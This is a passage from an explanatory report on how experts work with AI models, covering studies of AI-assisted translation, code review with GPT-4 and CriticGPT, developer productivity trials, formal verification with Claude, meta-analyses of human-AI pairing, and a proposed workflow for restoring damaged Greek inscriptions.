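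Readers of fiction also disagree with automatic scores. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by a pair of AI agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and revised their own drafts. The AI versions did better on all the automatic scores, but when readers compared short passages side by side, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 cases. After reading whole excerpts of about 30 pages, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

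The readers could not reliably tell the AI versions from the human ones, and tended to prefer whichever they believed was human. They were also judging the English, so a fluent mistranslation could have pleased them, which makes their preference good evidence about the reading experience but weak evidence about accuracy. Nobody edited the AI versions, so the study can't show whether a literary translator could have made them as good as the published ones.

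Post-editing is now part of how researchers judge translation systems. Many automatic scores compare a system's output with a reference translation, which traditionally came from a person working from scratch. For its 2026 task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. These may well be better references, since human ones often contain errors. But an edited text stays close to its draft, so scores based on similarity to that text will tend to be higher for the system that produced the draft, and for others like it.

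## Programmers who review code with a model's help

Programmers can run a line of code they doubt, whereas translators can only reread a doubtful sentence against the original. This should make a model's mistakes easier to catch in code, though many faults don't show when the code runs on ordinary inputs.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its function checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". The code reads well and works in a quick test, but it also opens files in a folder called /safedir-private.

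In code review, a model can write the code or comment on it. A person reviewing model-written code has to find faults in something that looks finished. A reviewer who gets a model's comments, whether a person or a model wrote the code, has to decide which comments are right and find any problems the comments miss. The experiments on model comments are better than those on model-written code.

### Starting from a model's review

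For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 people who had worked as professional developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers collected 72 reviews of short programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. They had planted 48 faults in the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, but no obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program.

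In a third of the reviews, developers started from scratch. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, change or delete. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written that list and had GPT-4 reword it, but they told participants that a model had generated it, to see how people would treat a nearly perfect tool.

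| | No model review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the reviewer added herself (average) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

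GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted faults on average, and the reviewers who were given them kept most of the comments. Yet their final reviews included no more of the planted faults than those of reviewers who started without GPT-4's review. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's review biased the reviewers who received it, who found hardly any planted faults that it had missed.

That may be right, but the totals don't prove it. If GPT-4 and the reviewers tended to find different faults, a reviewer who kept everything GPT-4 found and searched as well as usual should have reported about 71%:

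0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

At the other extreme, GPT-4 may have found only the easy faults that reviewers would have found anyway. In that case its review added nothing, and 50% is what we would expect without anchoring. The paper does not report how many of the faults that GPT-4 missed were found by the unaided reviewers, who read the same programs. That figure would show whether the aided reviewers were anchored. The sample was also small. Under the paper's statistical model, the result is compatible with GPT-4's review lowering the share of faults found from 50% to about 33%, or raising it to about 67%.

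Some evidence suggests that reviewers looked mainly where GPT-4 had pointed. For one program, three reviewers working without a model raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised three such issues. Part of this difference is automatic, because reviewers who keep the same comments are commenting on the same lines. Even so, a team that asks several people to review a change wants them to notice different things, and they do so less if they all start from one list.

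The extra comments were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the others that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear. GPT-4 also missed a serious bug in a number-conversion program that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

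Even reviewers given a list of every planted fault did not save time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. They could not know how good the list was, so they had to check each comment against the code. They kept practically all of the comments. Because the researchers planted no false comments, the study does not measure how often reviewers would correct one.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the planted faults. But short, self-contained programs make a model look more capable than it would on a real project. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT, again using GPT-4, reviewed 240 proposed changes on which people had left 739 comments. It recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the issues they had raised. Reviewers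 on a real project often know things that aren't in the code, such as how the team plans to use it.

Human comments are an imperfect standard. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study that classified 44% of review comments as not useful, so a model that doesn't reproduce a human comment hasn't necessarily missed something useful.

### When a comment works as a reminder

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), an experiment from before the current models, found that an existing comment can make reviewers better. In most review software, reviewers can see what colleagues have already written, and the researchers had suspected that this would narrow people's search.

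In one experiment, 85 developers reviewed a code change with three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind.

In one version, the comment was about a missing check, without which the code would crash if another part of the program passed it an empty value. Reviewers seldom think about this because they assume the other part will prevent it. Thirteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the second bug of this kind, compared with two of the 17 who did not see it. In the other version, the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and the comment made no detectable difference.

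The comment did not clearly distract programmers from the remaining bug. In the version with the missing check, 14 of the 21 who saw the comment (67%) found the other kind of bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who did not see it (82%). The difference could easily be chance in a group this small, but the experiment can't rule out a real loss.

The comments reviewers saw may explain why the two experiments had different results. Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers one correct comment about a serious bug, which taught them something to look for elsewhere. In the other experiment, GPT-4 gave reviewers about nine comments, many of them trivial, and reviewers can mistake a list that long for a finished review. A model that wrote one or two comments about easily forgotten kinds of bug might have an effect closer to that of the single comment. Neither experiment included comments that the researchers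 had made wrong on purpose, so neither shows how easily a false comment would persuade a reviewer.

The order of files also affects reviewers' attention. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan et al. in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if the file containing it came early in the review.

### CriticGPT: people, a critic model and both together

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two tasks by having people review ChatGPT's code with comments from a second model, CriticGPT. CriticGPT dates from 2024 and is based on GPT-4, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, but few other studies have compared people, models and the two together at finding faults in model-written code.

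To train CriticGPT, OpenAI's contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second network learned to predict these ratings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the network would rate highly. Because the raters knew about the planted bugs, they could check whether a critique had found them. Without a known bug to check for, they agreed with each other less and might not have noticed what a critique had missed.

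The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they did not know some of the programming libraries and some bugs were very hard to see. They add that some people could surely beat the model.

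Reviewers paired with CriticGPT received a form that already contained its comments. They often deleted some of these and less often added their own. They caught many more problems than people working alone and about as many as CriticGPT alone. They also reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working alone.

If we count only the bugs caught, this is augmentation without synergy, but that count leaves out what the reviewers contributed. A critic can catch more bugs by flagging more problems, but it will also flag more problems that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues varied how many problems CriticGPT flagged and plotted the real ones it caught against the false ones. The pairs did better than any point on that curve. Reviewers who only made CriticGPT more cautious would have stayed on the curve, so these reviewers were better than CriticGPT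 at telling its real bugs from its false ones.

Compared with people working alone, the pairs reported more real bugs but also more false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed bug would do. A false alarm about a stopwatch wastes ten minutes, while a missed hole in a payment system could be very expensive.

The comparison of pairs is limited because it used faults that a person had already noticed once. These were easier for people than the planted ones, so the test may not show how pairs do on faults that people tend to overlook. The code samples were also short, while a complex bug in a real program can span many files.

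OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who could see the critique judged the answer substantially worse than the first reviewer had in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique did so for only 6% of the answers first called "flawless". Part of the difference arose because CriticGPT reported problems in the more doubtful answers, and some of its critiques may have persuaded reviewers of problems that weren't there.

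### Faults in code that a model wrote

Researchers know much more about how often model-written code has faults than about how often developers notice them. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that bugs were widespread. The studies it reviewed most often reported functional bugs, in which the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The function that opens files from /safedir-private has a functional bug. The function runs smoothly, so a reviewer will find the bug only if she thinks about what the function is for.

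*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites security tests by Wessling in which 45% of code samples from AI models failed, and newer and larger models did no better than older ones. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that were attributed to AI tools. They found the highest rates of weaknesses in Python, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files.

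These rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what the tests can detect, and models have improved a great deal since. The rates don't measure whether review would have caught the weaknesses. Reviewers presumably missed the weakness in some of the GitHub files, and other files may never have been reviewed.

The same paper reports that Ji et al. found automation bias among developers, who trusted generated code too much, skipped careful review, and rated it more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. If so, a better reviewer would not help with some faults, because they get through when nobody looks for them rather than because they are hard to see.

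This evidence is thinner than the evidence from radiology. A better test would give reviewers the same faulty function and tell only some of them that a model wrote it.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Developers' impressions of a coding model cannot replace such tests, because developers have been badly wrong about something much easier to observe than a missed bug. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When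 AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made tasks take 19% longer, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The translators in Sarti's experiment made the opposite mistake and underrated their tool.

The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR (2026) reports on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and this time their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

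METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which also paid less than the first one. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble estimating how long each task took.

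The developers may still have some idea where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Some participants told METR that the quality of their work differed with AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. Completion time alone is therefore an incomplete measure, since a developer who finishes sooner may have checked less.

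### What running the code can catch

Unlike a damaged inscription, code has behaviour that anyone can observe. The hexadecimal converter in which GPT-4 found no fault should print FF for 255, but it prints 377 because it uses base 8. Running the program once exposes the mistake, however tidy the code looks or confident the reviewer is.

Programmers save such checks as tests, which pair an input with its expected result, and rerun them whenever the code changes. A test is good evidence partly because its result doesn't depend on how the code reads. Tests are weaker evidence when the same model writes both the tests and the code. If the code is based on a wrong interpretation of the task, the tests may be based on the same one, and the code will pass them.

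Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A programmer testing the /safedir function would probably try one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder, and both tests would pass. She would catch the bug only if she thought to test a folder with a similar name, and in that case she might have noticed the bug without the test.

Fuzz testing gets around this by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, but it only works if the program fails visibly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. The /safedir function, for example, can open private files without crashing. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic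 bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. The results still need checking, because no crash confirms that the model is right.

### What a proof can and cannot establish

A formal proof can show that code works for every input of a certain kind, while a test shows it for only one. Proving this starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step is valid.

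The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. In all the other fields, a plausible but wrong suggestion may fool the expert, as a wrong restoration may fool an epigrapher. The checker removes that risk for the proof itself.

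Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared components used to build other programs. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned existing fuzz tests, which try many inputs to look for crashes, into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash.

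The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, which is too much for people to review, but a checker makes that review unnecessary. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Because the proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, they would also expose faults introduced during compilation.

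According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. It doesn't cover programs that call a library differently, and a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. OpenNET reports a stronger result for one piece of software, the part of the Linux kernel that handles a compressed data format called zlib. That proof shows that the software follows the published standard, which specifies what the output should be.

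A wrong specification is harder to deal with. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three ways a verified program can fall short. The checker may reject the proof, the proof may have no connection to the specification, or the specification may not match what people wanted. Software can detect the first problem and some cases of the second. But a specification whose only condition is always true can pass both tests, and no software can detect a requirement that nobody wrote down.

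Kang et al. found two bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness. One got through because a specification was incomplete, and the other because the proof relied on a false assumption. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but he writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing a system is formally verified still doesn't give him much confidence in it, because people mean such different things by the phrase.

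People therefore still have to read the specifications and definitions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Another company, Succinct, reports the same in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Its staff had to compare every definition by hand with the paper they were formalizing, and they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions to make them clear enough to read.

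An auditor who reads a definition that Claude drafted is in a similar position to a translator with a machine draft. The definition may be fluent, plausible and slightly wrong, and the proof checker will not detect the error. She has far less to read than someone reviewing the full code, and she can compare the definition with the original paper. But researchers have not shown how many wrong definitions people catch, and the translators in Sarti's experiment missed more than half of the planted errors even though they had the source text.

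### Review when models write most of the code

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and a growing share elsewhere. METR estimated that by early 2026, about 4% of changes on GitHub came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

A model can produce 10,000 lines of code long before anyone can read them. The programs in Tufano's experiment averaged about 250 lines, and an unaided review took 42 minutes on average. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 lines would take about 28 hours, and the reviewers in the experiment typically missed half of the planted faults. Developers who know a project may well be faster, but not fast enough to keep up with a model.

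The laboratories have published little about how closely people read this code or how many faults they catch. Most of the wider discussion is opinion. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on practitioners' writing, including posts such as "AI-Generated Code Needs AI-Generated Reviews". Some of these posts come from companies that sell review tools.

In one public example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the company's toolkit for building AI agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some that appear only when two parts of a program run in a particular order. Reviewers easily miss such bugs, and tests may trigger them only occasionally. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't establish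 whether the code is correct. The count of 16 also doesn't show how many bugs remain, since nobody had planted a known number for the model to find.

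## Whether to pair an expert with a model, and how to arrange the work

In restoration, radiology, translation and code review, some expert-model pairs did better than either the expert or the model alone, while others did worse than the model alone. The average result across many fields is a starting point for deciding whether to pair an expert with a model, but it is a poor guide to any particular case.

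Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that average in their 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the model (*g* = −0.23). In October 2026, they published an update on generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results were similar (0.53 and −0.35), though the second figure comes from only the 171 comparisons that included the model alone.

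The measure *g* is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary. Suppose epigraphers' test scores typically vary by 10 points around their average. A *g* of 0.53 then means that epigraphers with a model score about 5 points higher than those without one, and a *g* of −0.35 means that epigraphers with a model score 3.5 points below the better of the epigraphers alone and the model alone. Researchers use *g* because it lets them combine experiments that measured accuracy, speed or the quality of an essay, but the combined average counts a gain in speed the same as a gain in accuracy.

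Results varied widely, and in both analyses over 90% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. A rough calculation from the spread reported in 2024 gives a plausible range of −2.4 to +1.9 for a new comparison between the pair and the better of the person or the model alone, so the pair could do much worse or much better. In 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured decision accuracy, the pair did better than both the person and the model.

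### When pairing is likely to pay

The best predictor of whether pairing helped in the 2024 analysis was whether the person or the model did better alone. Pairs did better than either alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the model alone when the model was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. Discounting could also contribute, since giving advice too little weight does more harm when the adviser is stronger than the expert. There are exceptions, such as the two students who were far weaker than Ithaca on their own but beat it with its help.

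The kind of task seemed to matter too. In a 2024 meta-analysis, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the model alone on decisions, where people chose among options or gave a number (*g* = −0.27). Pairs did slightly better than either alone on creation tasks, where people wrote or made something (*g* = 0.19). This difference between tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be zero.

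In the update, AI help improved people's work most when the model alone was stronger than they were, and models had their biggest lead on decisions. On creation tasks, people and models did about equally well alone. These findings are compatible with the 2024 result, because a person can gain a great deal from a much stronger model and still do worse than the model alone. But they make "use AI for creating, not deciding" a doubtful rule. Restoration is also hard to classify, since an epigrapher may write the missing words herself or choose them from a list.

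All these patterns are associations, because nobody randomly assigned experiments to have strong models or creative tasks, and experiments that differ in one way usually differ in others. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns in the update may be flukes. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

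A manager should therefore score her experts and her model separately on her own material. If the experts are clearly stronger, pairing them with the model will probably help. If the model is clearly stronger, she should pair them only if she can name relevant information that the experts have and the model lacks. Otherwise the experts' time is probably better spent on other cases, unless the law or safety requires a person to decide.

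### Should the expert answer first?

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the output and could change their answers.

The software put a red triangle beside any finding the model gave at least 60% confidence. Confidence of 59% means almost the same as 60%, so a sharp jump in diagnoses at that threshold would suggest that the triangle itself was influencing people. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. They hardly ever changed an answer after seeing it, so most of their 15-point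 rise must reflect real differences between the images. The other group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the model's output were misled less often by its errors but also benefited less from its correct answers. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right 66% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its output immediately. When the model was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first improves accuracy only when the model is wrong more than a third of the time.

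The bigger problem was that the radiologists who answered first barely used the model. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that differed from the model's. They also found the model less useful than the other radiologists did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when their answer differed from the model's. Surprisingly, they took no longer, averaging 189 seconds per image compared with 191 for the others.

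If the model is good, accuracy alone gives little reason to have experts answer before they see its output. There is more reason when nobody can check the result later, because an epigrapher's first answer is independent evidence and also shows what she would have done without the model.

### One answer, a ranked list or only evidence

None of the experiments with historians compared these three options directly. A list can help only when the right answer is on it but not at the top. That happens less often with a newer model like Stoicheia than it did with Ithaca, so a list is less useful now. A list also gives the expert more chances to replace a right first guess with a wrong alternative. With a single answer, she has to think of every alternative herself, as a translator does with a machine draft.

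Showing an expert only evidence, such as Aeneas's parallels, avoids suggesting a word to her. But historians did best when they also had the predictions, and working out every restoration from parallels takes time. A sensible compromise is to show the parallels first and the predictions afterwards, although nobody has tested whether that order reduces anchoring.

Whichever format a museum chooses, it should let the expert leave the gap empty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer any question. AI advice made them less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Epigraphers may resist this effect better than members of the public, but a list of twenty plausible words must still make it harder for them to justify leaving a gap empty.

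### Confidence scores and explanations

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither confidence scores nor explanations detectably changed how well pairs did. In the update, people improved more over working alone when explanations were provided, but this association could have another cause.

In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 members of the public judge whether statements were true. Each participant saw a confidence score, GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that statements rated at 80% were true about 80% of the time. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the model.

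They reached that score in a very different way, though. When the model gave a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. In a second experiment, people who had to judge every statement did better with the probabilities than without them. Reducing the probabilities to three rough levels worked about as well.

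Agarwal and colleagues also examined why participants didn't follow the model more. Participants gave its probabilities about the right weight but were too confident in their own evidence. If experts make the same mistake, praising the model won't help much, but showing them their own record on questions with known answers might. The radiologists described earlier seemed to underweight the AI instead, so the cause may differ between tasks.

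Scores like these help only if they are accurate. A museum can check them by hiding letters in intact texts and counting how often the model's "90%" guesses are right.

Explanations carry more risk because they can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found with chatbots. The safest explanations are ones the expert can check herself. An epigrapher can look up a parallel inscription, but she can't easily check a paragraph about why "assembly" suits the context.

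### Forcing a pause

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people catch more errors if the software makes them think before they see the model's suggestion. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 75% of meals.

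Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to answer first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On meals that the AI got wrong, anchoring lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when people saw the suggestion immediately and by 22 points when the software made them pause first. Total accuracy barely changed, so people must also have rejected some correct suggestions. The figures imply that their accuracy on meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. They became more sceptical in general, and perhaps also somewhat better at spotting errors. The three kinds of pause worked about equally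 well.

People found the versions with a pause more complicated. Those who liked and trusted their version most tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its software by user survey could easily pick a worse version.

Every version with AI showed four ranked replacements, so the experiment didn't test whether a list is better than a single answer. It also didn't involve experts. A 30-second wait would make little difference to an epigrapher who spends nine minutes on a gap, but it could matter to a translator or programmer who accepts suggestions every few seconds. It would also annoy them and might take as much time as the model saves.

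### Recruiters who took less care with a better model

People have few reasons to stay alert when they work with a good model. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The correct answers came from the applicants' scores in an international survey of adult skills. Some recruiters had a model they knew was 85% accurate, and some had one they knew was 75% accurate. Others had a perfect model or none.

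Recruiters with the 85% model spent less time on each application than those with the 75% model, followed its advice more often, and made slightly worse decisions. Dell'Acqua concluded that a firm may get better results by giving its staff a worse model.

That conclusion is much weaker than the finding about effort. The difference in decisions was statistically significant only on a scale that included the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker model and 74.4% with the better one. Recruiters with the better model would have scored 85% if they had simply followed it, so they must have overturned about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones for every 100 applications.

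Collins therefore argues that the recruiters should have relied on the models more. He also points out that Dell'Acqua gave the two groups different wording as well as different numbers, telling one that its model performed "very well" and the other that its model performed "well". Nobody knows whether the wording or the numbers affected the recruiters.

A museum should expect its staff to take less care as the model improves, which matters if they are the only people who could catch its remaining mistakes. But it shouldn't choose a worse model to keep them attentive.

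### Mixing in known errors

Another way to keep people alert is to insert errors on purpose. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recommend that organizations do this and measure how many their staff catch, but they did not test it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on applications when their model made more mistakes, which is a little encouraging, but their decisions were hardly any better.

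Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measurement. An organization can see from ordinary records how often an expert overrules the model, but not whether she was right to. When it has planted an error itself, it knows she should overrule the model and can check whether she did.

Each planted error takes up an expert's time, and someone has to make sure that none reaches a patient or a published edition. Experts may also learn to spot the planted errors, and a few planted errors give only a rough idea of how many errors an expert catches.

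### Giving each the cases it handles best

In all the arrangements so far, the expert and the model work on the same case. The alternative is to divide the work between them. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided it in advance.

Dividing the work between a person and a model can improve results, but not if the weaker partner does the most important part. In a study by Hemmer et al., a model learned both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it expected to do better and gave the person the rest. Together they scored 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In a study by Lai et al., a model wrote summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote themselves scored 5.8.

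In the 2026 update, dividing the work between people and a model was associated with better results than using people alone or whichever of the two did better alone. Agarwal and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested this arrangement directly in their second fact-checking experiment. The best system let the model decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain statements along with the model's probabilities. Hiding the probabilities made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from assigning each statement to whichever was better suited to judge it, rather than from having people and the model consider the same statement.

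Pairing people with a model helps less as the model improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best system would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

The main drawback is that nobody looks at the cases the model decides, so its confident mistakes go through. A fact-checking website can correct them when readers complain, but a wrong restoration may never draw a complaint. As a compromise, the Swedish screening trial had one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the rest.

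### A museum with 200 damaged texts

Suppose a museum has 200 unpublished Greek inscriptions, each with one important gap, two epigraphers to restore them, and a model that offers parallels and a ranked list of candidate restorations. The following arrangement combines the results above with some guesswork and does not copy any single experiment's design.

An assistant first hides 300 stretches of surviving text in the museum's inscriptions, similar in length to the real gaps, and runs the model on them, which takes none of the epigraphers' time. Suppose the model gets 95% of the short gaps in stock phrases right, but only 60% of the others. If 60 of the real gaps are short and in stock phrases, one epigrapher can check the model's first guess for each against the stone. She should expect about three of those guesses to be wrong, and perhaps more, since damaged texts may be harder to restore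 than the test passages.

The other 140 gaps need more care. Each epigrapher takes 70 and follows the same steps:

1. Working from a typed transcription and her usual database, she writes a restoration or leaves the gap empty, and notes how sure she is.
2. She looks at the model's parallels, then at its top five candidates. She keeps or changes her answer and gives a reason in one line.
3. If her first answer differs from the model's first guess, her colleague restores the gap independently, then compares the two versions without knowing which is the model's.
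4. They check the result against the stone or a photograph, looking for traces of letters that the model did not use.

The expert answers first because nobody will ever be able to check most of these restorations, so an independent answer is valuable even if it is a little less accurate. The colleague's reading happens without the expert having to ask for it, because the veterinary radiologists who answered first seldom changed their minds or wanted a second opinion.

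The assistant also mixes in 40 of the hidden stretches, half of which the model got right and half wrong. Both epigraphers restore all 40, spread across the whole project. In a typed transcription these look like any other gap, and the errors are ones the model actually made. If the epigraphers disagree with the model on half of the 140 real gaps, each epigrapher will do about 145 restorations. At nine minutes per restoration, that takes about 22 hours, plus the time spent at the stones.

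For every gap, the museum should record the first answer, the model's list, the answer after seeing it, the reason for any change, and the time taken at each step. The hidden stretches might then give results like these, with 40 attempts in each column:

| Correct answers | Model's first guess was right | Model's first guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's output | 24 | 18 |
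| After seeing it | 36 | 14 |

Where the model was wrong, the epigraphers lost four right answers, a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points from anchoring. Where it was right, they gained 12. With a model that is right on 60% of such gaps, their overall accuracy would rise from 54% to 68%, so the museum should keep the arrangement and look closely at the four lost answers. Those losses could still be due to chance. If no other answers changed where the model was wrong, chance alone would make all four changes go the same way about 1 time in 8.

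Several other signs would point to anchoring or automation bias:

- An epigrapher switches to the model's first guess about as often when it is wrong as when it is right.
- She tends to choose whatever is at the top. The assistant can test this by swapping the first two candidates for some of the hidden stretches.
- She fills gaps that she had left empty, and her only reason is that the word fits.
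- The two epigraphers give different first answers but then settle on the same wrong word.
- As the weeks pass, her first answers become quicker, emptier and less accurate, because she is waiting for the list.

She may be working faster because she is getting better at the work, so speed alone is not a bad sign. The museum should also watch for the opposite problem, which is ignoring good advice from the model. In the example, the epigraphers began with 16 wrong answers where the model was right and ended with four. If they had ended with 14, they would have had this problem.

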